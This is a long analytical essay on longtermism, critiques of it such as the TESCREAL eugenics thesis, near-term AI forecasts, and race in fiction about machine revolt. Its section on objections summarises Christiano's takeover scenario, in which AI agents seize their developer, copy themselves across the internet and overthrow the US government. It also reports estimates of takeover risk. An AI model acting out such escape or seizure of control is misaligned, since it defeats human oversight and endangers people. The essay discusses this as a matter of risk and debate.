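By Bostrom's calculation, cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much as a program certain to save a million people this year, although there is a 99.999999% chance that the cut will make no difference. Wenzlhuemer, in *Dreaming in millennia*, describes a donor choosing between AI safety research and mosquito nets that would save several hundred people from malaria in the coming year. The calculation overwhelmingly favors the research, although it would save no one today.

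In the doctoral thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) names four moral assumptions behind such arguments: a period of history in which people live good lives is better than an empty one; the value of each period is largely independent of what happens in the others; when a period occurs does not affect its value; and a gamble is worth exactly its expected value. People with quite different moral theories can accept all four, but anyone who rejects one of them can resist the conclusion.

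The calculation also assumes that if humanity survives this danger, it will survive the later ones. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing the risk, partly by neglecting how risks accumulate. Suppose that every later century carries a one-in-six chance of extinction, which is Ord's figure for existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Humanity could then expect only (1 − 1/6) ÷ 1/6 = 5 more centuries after this one. At a billion lives per century, Bostrom's cut in risk would save 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million. His figure would hold only if the risk fell to about one in ten million per century. Longtermists often expect a steep fall, but Wenzlhuemer reports that Thorstad is not convinced by any of the usual reasons for it, which appeal to wisdom, economic growth or space settlement.

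### Can the numbers outweigh any injustice?

The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that the number of possible future people seems to "drown out current moral problems" and to justify almost any means of protecting them. If a government drove a million people off their land to build something that lowered the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, and all of them died, the longtermist calculation would still put the gain at a hundred times the loss. Crary grants that some longtermists actively oppose violence, but thinks their theory gives them few safeguards against it. The critic Émile Torres, writing in Truthdig, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent general AI. Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population".

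Crary's objection is also about who bears the losses, which Bostrom's formula leaves out, along with who is responsible for them. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and longtermist, guessed that some people would survive 15 degrees of global warming. Ord wrote that 13 degrees would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary replies that such rankings make the deaths climate change already causes look less urgent, and that most of these deaths are among racialized and Indigenous groups whom past injustice has left exposed.

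### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Critics often cite one passage in Beckstead's thesis as proof that longtermism favors the rich. He writes that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. He argues that people in rich countries innovate more and are more productive, so saving them may have larger "ripple effects" on the future. Wenzlhuemer reports the passage as an argument that saving lives in poor countries deserves less priority.

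The passage is more guarded than this summary. Beckstead writes only that the claim "now seems more plausible" to him, "other things being equal". Two pages earlier, he sets aside questions of justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. He says at the outset that by "important" he means only good or bad for the world as a whole, and that he has no great confidence in his thesis. The phrase "other things being equal" also sets aside differences in cost. Saving a life usually costs far more in a rich country, so Beckstead isn't telling donors to move their money there. In a note he added later, which Crary reports, he denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and said it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first.

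These qualifications matter, but the reasoning still makes the importance of saving someone depend partly on how much that person produces. Much of the productivity gap goes back to colonial rule, so the method can turn an old injustice into a reason to favor those who gained from it. Crary points out that Beckstead has not disavowed the reasoning. The reasoning is also doubtful on its own terms. If the existential-risk framing is right, the most innovative countries are producing the most dangerous technology, so innovation is not clearly good for the long-run future.

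A longtermist can reject Beckstead's remark without giving up the argument about extinction. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal form, which the standard arguments support, from an expansive form, in which effects on the far future determine the value of nearly every choice. Comparing two patients in two countries requires something like the expansive form, and Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether it is true.

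### People who may never exist

Critics accuse longtermists of replacing people who have claims on us with imaginary ones. Unlike a girl with malaria, the 10¹⁶ future people in Bostrom's calculation can't ask for help or resent a refusal, and they will never exist if humanity dies out. Torres asks who cares whether 10⁵⁸ digital people, another of Bostrom's estimates, ever come to live in computer simulations.

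Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, answer with a principle the critics share. Most people now think everyone's welfare matters equally, whatever their race, gender, class or country, and Barrett and Schmidt argue that it also matters equally no matter when they live. But this reply works best for people who will exist whatever we do. If a company buries waste that poisons a village in 200 years, it wrongs the villagers. Extinction is different because it leaves no later people to be wronged. To count their absence as a loss, longtermists need the further claim that adding happy people makes the world better.

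Philosophers disagree about that claim. Beckstead argues that views that give less weight to "extra" people face extreme difficulties. Most people think it is wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in agony. If a possible child's suffering counts against creating her, defenders of these views need to explain why her happiness would count for nothing. Crary rejects the question, which she thinks arises only for people who try to assess lives from no particular point of view.

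Critics of longtermism can still care about the future. Whyte's account of Anishinaabe thought includes duties to descendants, and Crary credits environmental and anti-racist movements with having long fought for a livable future. The dispute is over whether such duties grow with the number of people who could exist.

### Crary on existing institutions

Crary's broader criticism is of effective altruists' method, which compares actions by the wellbeing they produce, from what some of them call "the point of view of the universe". She argues that an injustice such as racism persists through particular institutions, and that nobody can recognize it without knowing their history and what they do. She concludes that the method overlooks such injustices and favors measures that leave the institutions in place. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes her description of effective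 altruism as "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address".

Crary argues that longtermism inherits the problem. Her evidence is that MacAskill and Ord mainly recommend clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements on emissions, all of which fit within the present economic system. MacAskill does say that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary calls this empty rhetoric because he recommends donating to non-profits as the way to achieve it. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) extends the charge to AI companies, arguing that longtermism lets their leaders present building general AI as philanthropy and excuses the damage they do on the way.

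Some effective altruists reply that they could in principle assess social movements, or use the methods of sociologists and political theorists. Crary thinks their abstract standpoint rules this out, which seems too strong, since someone can study how a colonial land law works and then estimate what its repeal would achieve. Her complaint about what the movement has recommended is more convincing, though it applies poorly to some recent proposals. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about AI takeover, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. That would be a drastic change for the industry, although it would not by itself change who owns the companies or profits from them.

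### How longtermists limit the argument

Many people who value future lives do not accept everything the calculation implies. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) do not assume consequentialism, the theory that the right act is always the one with the best results. They defend strong longtermism both about what would be best and about what people ought to do, but they treat these as separate questions. This leaves room for side constraints, rules that forbid certain acts even when breaking them would do more good. Such a rule could forbid the government in the earlier example from sacrificing a million people.

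Side constraints are less help against the charge of neglect, because a donor who funds AI research instead of mosquito nets hasn't violated anyone's rights. According to Wenzlhuemer, Hupfer argues in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* that even weaker versions of longtermism, combined with effective altruists' usual tests for choosing causes, lead to neglect of the neediest people in the near future.

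Limits on aggregation, the adding up of benefits to different people, offer a stronger objection. Bostrom's cut in risk raises each possible future person's chance of existing by one in 100 million, while the program saves the life of each of its million beneficiaries. Someone who refuses to let many weak claims outweigh strong ones will choose the program. Another approach gives additional generations less weight once there have been enough good lives. Beckstead discusses this approach at length and rejects it.

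Beckstead admits he can't solve the problem of tiny probabilities. He shows that the simplest assumptions behind his thesis lead to "fanaticism", in which even the smallest chance of an infinitely good outcome beats any chance of a finite one. Torres illustrates a related problem with Pascal's mugging. A mugger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over $5, and because you can't be certain that he is lying, paying has the higher expected value. A rule of ignoring chances below one in a million would let you keep the $5. It would also make Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ irrelevant, but not a 1% risk that governments could halve.

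Others doubt that anyone can predict the distant effects well enough. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) tests this objection with models. According to Wenzlhuemer's summary, Askell and Neth argue that even someone who gives the present no special priority has strong reasons to focus on near-term consequences, because those are the ones she can estimate.

### The case for concern about people now alive

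A person can reject longtermism entirely and still worry about AI. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction within the next few years means 80 million expected deaths among them, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
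| 0.000001 percentage points | 80 | 100 million |
| 0.0125 percentage points | 1 million | 1.25 trillion |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

If only living people count, the program that saves a million people is worth over 12,000 times as much as Bostrom's tiny cut in risk. Work on AI would have to reduce the risk by an eightieth of a percentage point to match the program. That is much harder than meeting the longtermist standard, but a successful international agreement could plausibly do it.

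Leaving out future people also changes how much worse one catastrophe is than another. A disaster that kills 99% of humanity is then almost as bad as one that kills everyone. For a longtermist, the survival of the last 1% may matter more than the survival of the other 99%, since every later generation depends on it.

Some of longtermism's critics also accept that extinction risk matters for the sake of present people or the next few generations. In Truthdig, Torres dismisses the loss of humanity's "potential" but says that of course people should care about extinction, because they and everyone they love would die. According to Tristan D's (2024) summary of their article, *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, Lundgren and Kudlek hold that considering only the present and the next few generations is enough to show that avoiding existential risks is important. In the forum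 discussion of that article, a longtermist replies that agreement with traditional morality is no objection to longtermism, and that traditional moralists have almost always neglected these risks.

### Why many expect dangerous AI soon

The case based on living people depends heavily on timing, since a catastrophe in 2150 would kill almost nobody alive today. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

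Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed only three months earlier. The largest influence on their new timelines was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and Lifland and colleagues warn that their quickly written analysis may contain errors. However, several simpler extrapolations also point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

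Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, transcribes a November 16 interview with Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking for himself rather than the board, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed, and he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his view partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

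Others share his alarm. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar warning at that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that he now thinks enormous changes may come within months instead of years.

In his Toronto lecture, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and nobody can stop them. This is not the same as extinction, but he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If takeovers would kill one person in ten on average, his 10% estimate of the chance of a takeover implies 80 million expected deaths (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.1). Even the superforecasters' much lower median of 0.4% for extinction by 2100 would mean 32 million expected deaths among people alive today, though many of them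 would have died of other causes by then.

### Which objections remain

If the argument is limited to people now alive, nobody has to decide whether it is a loss when a possible person never exists. This also excludes Beckstead's ripple effects, so a Kenyan farmer's life counts for as much as a Californian programmer's.

The figure of 80 million expected deaths is only as credible as the 1% probability behind it, so objections to that probability still apply. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, finds skeptics who say that other threats are more credible, that nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to AI doom, or that the danger is too distant to influence now. The recent forecasts count against the last reason more than the other two. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about AI catastrophe would make poverty, global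 health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

Some of the critics' doubts have become harder to defend. Crary argued in April 2026 that self-improving AI would need agency, meaning the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and that there was no clear reason to expect language models to have this ability. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, whether or not it has agency in that sense. Torres's objection that nobody has explained how AI could kill everyone is still a serious objection to predictions of literal extinction. It matters less for Christiano's scenario, summarized by Häggström, in which AI agents seize control of the company that built them, copy themselves across the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano's 10% is still one expert's judgment, and METR's reviewers rated the catastrophic risk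 from the models Anthropic had in July as low.

Objections to giving existential risk priority also survive. Reducing a large danger is not automatically the best use of the next dollar, since that depends on how much the dollar reduces it, and hardly anyone can show that a particular project lowers the risk by an eightieth of a percentage point. In 2023, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both, since responsible regulation has to deal with both. This is a good answer to the call to stop talking about doomsday, but it doesn't settle which risks should come first when money or political attention runs short.

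Some obligations don't depend on that ranking. Truthdig reports that a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and that the work left some of them traumatized. If the company wronged them, it owes them compensation whether the chance of an AI takeover is 10% or zero.

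## The charge that the pursuit of general AI descends from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat longtermism as the latest of seven related ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after their initials. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build general AI, a system that could do most or all of the mental work people do, and that all seven descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies biased algorithms, and Torres is a philosopher who was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" was published in *First Monday* in April 2024, but they had used the acronym publicly since 2023.

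Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that they drew on writings by leading figures, journalism about funding, and histories of eugenics. Their argument has five parts:

1. The same people and organizations turn up across the seven ideologies.
2. The ideologies descend from Anglo-American eugenics by way of transhumanism.
3. Their followers have kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence.
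4. They expect general AI to bring either utopia or apocalypse, and treat both prospects as reasons to build it themselves.
5. Companies use the language of "safety" to escape accountability for harm they already do.

The people and dates in this table come mainly from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Central belief | Leading figures and dates |
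|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957; a movement formed in the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More; Extropy Institute, 1988–2006 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon make change too fast to comprehend | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky; the word dates from 1991 |
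| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel; manifesto of 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason much better | Yudkowsky; the web forum LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord; Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves; late 2010s |

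The charge contains three claims that need separate testing, since a reader can accept some and reject others: that the ideas are historically connected to eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement, and that work on AI risk is suspect as a result. The ideas may share a history with eugenics even if their present followers don't share the eugenicists' prejudices. Followers who are prejudiced may still be right about the danger of AI.

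### Shared founders and funders

The personal connections are real. Bostrom posted on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped found longtermism. In a conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres adds that Bostrom's Oxford institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky, another Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong.

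Funding came through the same networks. According to Globaia, the billionaire Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Thiel also invested in DeepMind after its founders met him around the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected an intelligence explosion. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

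Some other links are looser. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Elon Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". An effective altruist who buys mosquito nets and reads LessWrong would meet this definition even if she dismisses immortality and space colonies.

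### From Galton to general AI

The lineage begins with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to stop others from having any. California sterilized people it deemed unfit from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's program as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. A second wave emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation.

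The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. He wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself" if it wished, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. A prominent eugenicist therefore did popularize transhumanism's name and aim. But Globaia's timeline has no transhumanist entry for the 31 years between Huxley's essay and the founding of the Extropy Institute. The Extropians could have got their ideas from him or from science fiction, which Bostrom's *Apology for an Old Email* recalls as a subject of their mailing list. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, also names nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a root of the movement. Since transhumanism has several roots, it need not have taken its values from eugenics.

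Gebru relies on the first book about general AI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, to connect transhumanism to AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel's stated aim was "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a subtle influence and was surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics". Goertzel's book is good evidence of a link between transhumanism and AI, but it is evidence of a link to eugenics only if transhumanism counts as eugenics.

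Torres says the pursuit of general AI uncontroversially descends from eugenics, since transhumanism is a form of what philosophers call "liberal eugenics". Bostrom denies supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He points out that bioethicists sometimes use the word broadly enough to cover genetic screening during IVF, and he favors wide parental choice, including some enhancements. Much of this disagreement is about the word "eugenics", and the moral difference lies in coercion. California's officials decided who could have children, while parents who choose among embryos decide for themselves. Torres replies that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, as it might if parents felt they had to enhance their children to keep up. That is a reason to worry about genetic enhancement, but it doesn't apply to software that writes code or proves theorems, which doesn't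 involve selecting children.

### Ranking people by intelligence

The belief that intelligence determines people's worth is the most likely thing to have passed from eugenics to AI, if anything did. Gebru and Torres find it in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers. Bostrom wrote that advanced civilization might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, that such people seemed to have fewer children in some places, and that humanity might therefore evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". First-wave eugenicists had the same fear. Bostrom then played the danger down, noting that IQ scores had risen over the past century and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it. The passage is therefore poor evidence that he thought the danger serious, but it helps show how his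 definition of existential risk, which measures loss by humanity's technological potential, could include a eugenicist's worry.

The most damaging document is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a student in London. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes him as writing "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and saying that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought most people would interpret the sentence.

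Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives. He said that he completely repudiated the email and that it had not represented his views even in 1996. He attributed some disparities in skills and cognitive capacity to unequal education, nutrition and health care. He said he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups.

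Torres wrote that Bostrom apologized for the slur but "didn't walk back his claim about race and 'intelligence'". This is only partly fair, because Bostrom repudiated the whole email, though he did not call the claim false in his passage on genetics. In one of the sharpest responses, a contributor to *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a thread on the effective altruism movement's forum, heard a "dog-whistle" in that passage and thought Bostrom might still hold such views to some degree. Oxford University investigated, and in August 2023 it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to an extract he added to the apology.

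The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score called PELTIV, for "potential expected long-term instrumental value", to rate people in the movement. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points and that only an IQ above 120 could earn any. According to Globaia, working on AI raised the score, while working on poverty or climate change lowered it. The score is a clear case of the preoccupation with IQ that Gebru and Torres describe, although it ranked people by their usefulness to the movement rather than their fitness to have children.

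These examples show that some influential people in the movement have held such attitudes, but not how common the attitudes are. Torres described the first article in a Truthdig series as a catalog of "some of the more egregious and shocking instances", and most large groups with decades of archived email would be embarrassed by a catalog of their worst statements. Finding out whether the attitudes are unusually widespread would require a survey that asked effective altruists, AI researchers and other graduates the same questions about race, disability and intelligence. The paper relied on texts and journalism, which could not provide that comparison.

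The charge of ranking by intelligence also applies to some people in the bundle more than others. Eugenicists held that more intelligent people had a better claim to populate the future. A person who would welcome machines as humanity's successors because they are smarter extends that ranking beyond our species. But someone who wants AI development stopped so that ordinary people survive rejects the ranking, because they assume that a smarter mind has no right to replace us.

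### People who want AI stopped and people who want it faster

Gebru and Torres put both Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky in the bundle. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, calls developing AI a moral obligation, while Yudkowsky expects general AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone and has endorsed military strikes on data centers, if necessary, to prevent it. Torres argues that the two camps differ mainly over the probability of disaster and want much the same future if it can be avoided. Yudkowsky's remark about a "viable reproductive population" supports this, since he added that with enough survivors there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

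Brennan concedes much of this point in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a mostly hostile reply. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly disagree about nearly everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in choosing leaders by vote.

The grouping therefore works as a description of shared assumptions, but it explains less than Gebru and Torres want it to. They say these ideologies drive the race to build general AI, but the same beliefs lead one man to celebrate the race and another to consider bombing to stop it, so they cannot explain it by themselves. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls the ideologies "no less integral". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a more commercial process, in which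 companies such as OpenAI took up the term "AGI" in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing. A firm can copy its rivals to keep its customers without holding any view about posthumans. Many founders and early investors of the leading companies did come from these circles, so the ideologies explain how the race began more convincingly than why it continues.

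Scientists who came to fear AI late are even harder for the critics to explain. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had not belonged to the bundle. She said that Bengio became alarmed after talking to Max Tegmark, and noted that a student of Hinton's had co-founded OpenAI. Contact with a believer is weak evidence of why someone changed his mind, especially when AI systems were improving quickly. If critics attribute every such change of mind to the ideology, they cannot treat any of them as evidence of danger. The fear is also common among people with no visible tie to these circles, including the Black and Hispanic Americans who told YouGov they were very concerned about AI ending the human race.

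Gebru and Torres answer part of this objection. Jaiswal reports that they grant that some people working toward general AI don't share these views, but maintain that the ideologies drive the race anyway. This makes sense for an engineer working toward goals that founders and investors have set, but it doesn't cover an outsider who looks at the same systems and independently concludes that they are dangerous.

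### Utopia, apocalypse and "safety"

Gebru and Torres describe utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin" because both make general AI the most important project in history and its builders humanity's saviors. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called "doom" the default outcome of misaligned general AI but still held that people should build an aligned version. In 2023, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to extinction while announcing a team to help the company build it safely. Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause that year and founded xAI three months later. Gebru herself says that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever he cannot control a leading AI company, which explains his behavior well without invoking eugenics.

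*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a statement of the thesis from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the movement to build general AI harms marginalized groups and centralizes power while using talk of safety and benefiting humanity "to evade accountability". One part of the argument is about engineering and does not depend on any link to eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system intended for every task, because it has no defined job to test it against, and that developers should build systems for specific purposes instead. Meta, for example, advertised its model Galactica as able to summarize academic papers and solve math problems, among other things, and withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

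The evidence about motives is more mixed. Gebru cites OpenAI, which told Congress that AI needed regulation but later suggested that it might have to leave the European Union when the EU moved to regulate AI. This shows that a company can ask for rules in general and resist particular ones, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's warnings of extinction won it gentler treatment. The accusation also doesn't fit campaigners who want AI companies to stop work altogether. They may exaggerate the danger, but they are hardly helping the companies avoid scrutiny.

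### Does the ancestry make work on AI risk suspect?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attack the thesis from the left. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they share some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites but say Gebru and Torres have turned a loose set of philosophies into a conspiracy, ignoring the progressive wing of each. They also worry that wholesale condemnation discourages people from thinking about emerging technologies when they most need to. The word "conspiracy" is unfair, since Gebru and Torres rely largely on public statements and investments. The point about progressive wings is stronger, because if transhumanists can be socialists or libertarians, we can infer little from the label alone about how someone regards the poor or the disabled.

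Other replies distinguish affiliation from endorsement. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* complains that critics use the label to attribute the worst traits of anyone who holds one of these beliefs to everyone who holds any of them. Brennan accuses Torres of treating everyone who accepts one idea in the bundle as accepting the rest, and points out that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. This objection is fair for most ordinary members, but less so for leaders such as Bostrom, who have written in favor of several of the ideas.

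A more mischievous reply applies the critics' method to their own ideas. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarianism to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. If an unwelcome ancestry discredited an idea, the same objection would apply to theirs. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias. The eugenics charge, like other debunking arguments, relies on a belief's history, which doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

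Brennan argues that the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is factual: people who think AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years worry about AI, and people who disagree worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. That goes too far, since people who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about whether to fund work on it if only some of them give moral weight to possible future people. But Brennan is right that people can be alarmed by a danger to those now alive without holding a theory about posthumans.

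Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technological progress, citing an article in which Torres proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines to survive. This is a serious question about Torres's politics, but it does not affect whether the seven ideologies descend from eugenics. Gebru, who describes herself as a technologist, can believe they do without wanting innovation to end.

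The thesis is a reason to look closely at what AI risk researchers mean by "intelligence", "potential" and "flourishing", since a definition written in those terms was once broad enough to include worries about who was having too many children. It does not cast doubt on a test showing that a model can break into computer systems.

### The thesis in 2025 and 2026

Supporters now use the acronym to explain the industry as a whole. Torres says that the TESCREAL framework addresses "root causes", while criticisms of AI's energy use, labor practices and deepfakes address consequences. In January 2025 Jaiswal, a human rights consultant, called the link between general AI and eugenics "disturbing" and praised the paper for connecting the concerns of several fields. According to a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article, hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki, people also use the word to criticize a belief system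 they associate with Big Tech. It's Her Factory's *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction* defines TESCREAL as the analytic philosopher's version of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement on the far right. That definition is a poor fit for an effective altruist who votes for liberals and donates to malaria charities.

Hughes and Sennesh continued their criticism of the acronym in Bungacast's podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also discussed what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might be. Other critics of the existential-risk framing argue on different grounds. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to "longtermist abstractions" because, they argue, analytic weaknesses in these abstractions undermine effective governance. They say they take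 long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, along with current ones, and want public debate to focus on accountability.

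## Race and gender in stories of machine revolt

Gebru and Torres looked for prejudice in the writings and friendships of people who build or warn about general AI. Other critics look for it in stories and pictures of an AI takeover, where they find old fears of Asian conquerors, disobedient women and slaves who rise against their masters. What this proves is less clear, because a real danger can also resemble an old fear.

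### A revolt of manufactured workers

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, in which a factory on a remote island makes artificial people from a flesh-like substance and sells them as cheap labor. Governments arm them as soldiers. Humans, with little left to do, stop having children. The robots rebel and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

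The word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for forced labor. *Une dystopie robotique au théâtre ?*, a French study of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, cites a scholar who connects it with an Old Slavic word for slave. Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own* notes that Bohemia abolished serfdom only in 1848, so it was still in living memory for Czechs when the play was written. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes Radius, who leads the revolt: "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others." The literary journal Blackbird (2022) describes the robots as "sentient enslaved individuals" who destroy their makers, and lists the profit motive among the causes of humanity's end.

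Slaveholders had long feared something similar. After enslaved people in Haiti defeated the French and founded their own state in 1804, planters elsewhere in the Americas feared for decades that it would happen again. People who rule by force may expect those beneath them to do the same if they get the chance, and Radius fulfills that expectation. But the play can be read at least as well as a story about class. Čapek wrote it soon after the Russian Revolution, and Bohemia's lords and serfs were both white. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, identifies another fear, that humanlike machines will turn into machinelike humans. An assembly-line worker might have felt that fear without thinking of revolt.

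### Why imagined machines look white

In later films, rebel machines seldom look like the people whom Europeans enslaved. Cave and Dihal try to explain why in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). They examined humanoid robots, chatbots and voice assistants, stock images, and film and television. HAL 9000, the Terminator and the artificial people of *Blade Runner* all have white actors' faces or voices. The one Hispanic robot they found in American productions, Bender in *Futurama*, also has a white actor's voice. They also retell an anecdote about the team that taught Apple's Siri to understand Australian, Singaporean and Indian English. When one member asked about African American English, his boss answered that Apple's products were for "the premium market".

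Experiments support part of their case. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recolored photographs of a robot to match the skin of white and Black people. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned it the matching race, and between 7% and 20% said that race did not apply. In another study, Black and East Asian androids attracted more than twice as many dehumanizing online comments as a white one. These studies show that people can assign a race to a machine, but not that they see one in glossy white plastic. White is also a common color for appliances such as refrigerators. The evidence from stock pictures is thin, since only four of the top results in Cave and Dihal's first image search showed human hands or humanoid robots.

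Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why AI is portrayed as white. First, white designers and filmmakers may treat whiteness as the default. This explanation is incomplete, because the same industries have often made aliens non-white, as with Ming the Merciless, the East Asian caricature who menaces Flash Gordon. Second, Western culture has long associated white people with intelligence, professional work and power, the qualities people expect of AI. White people who imagine being overtaken therefore picture "superlatives of themselves", such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. Third, white machine servants would let white households do without workers of color.

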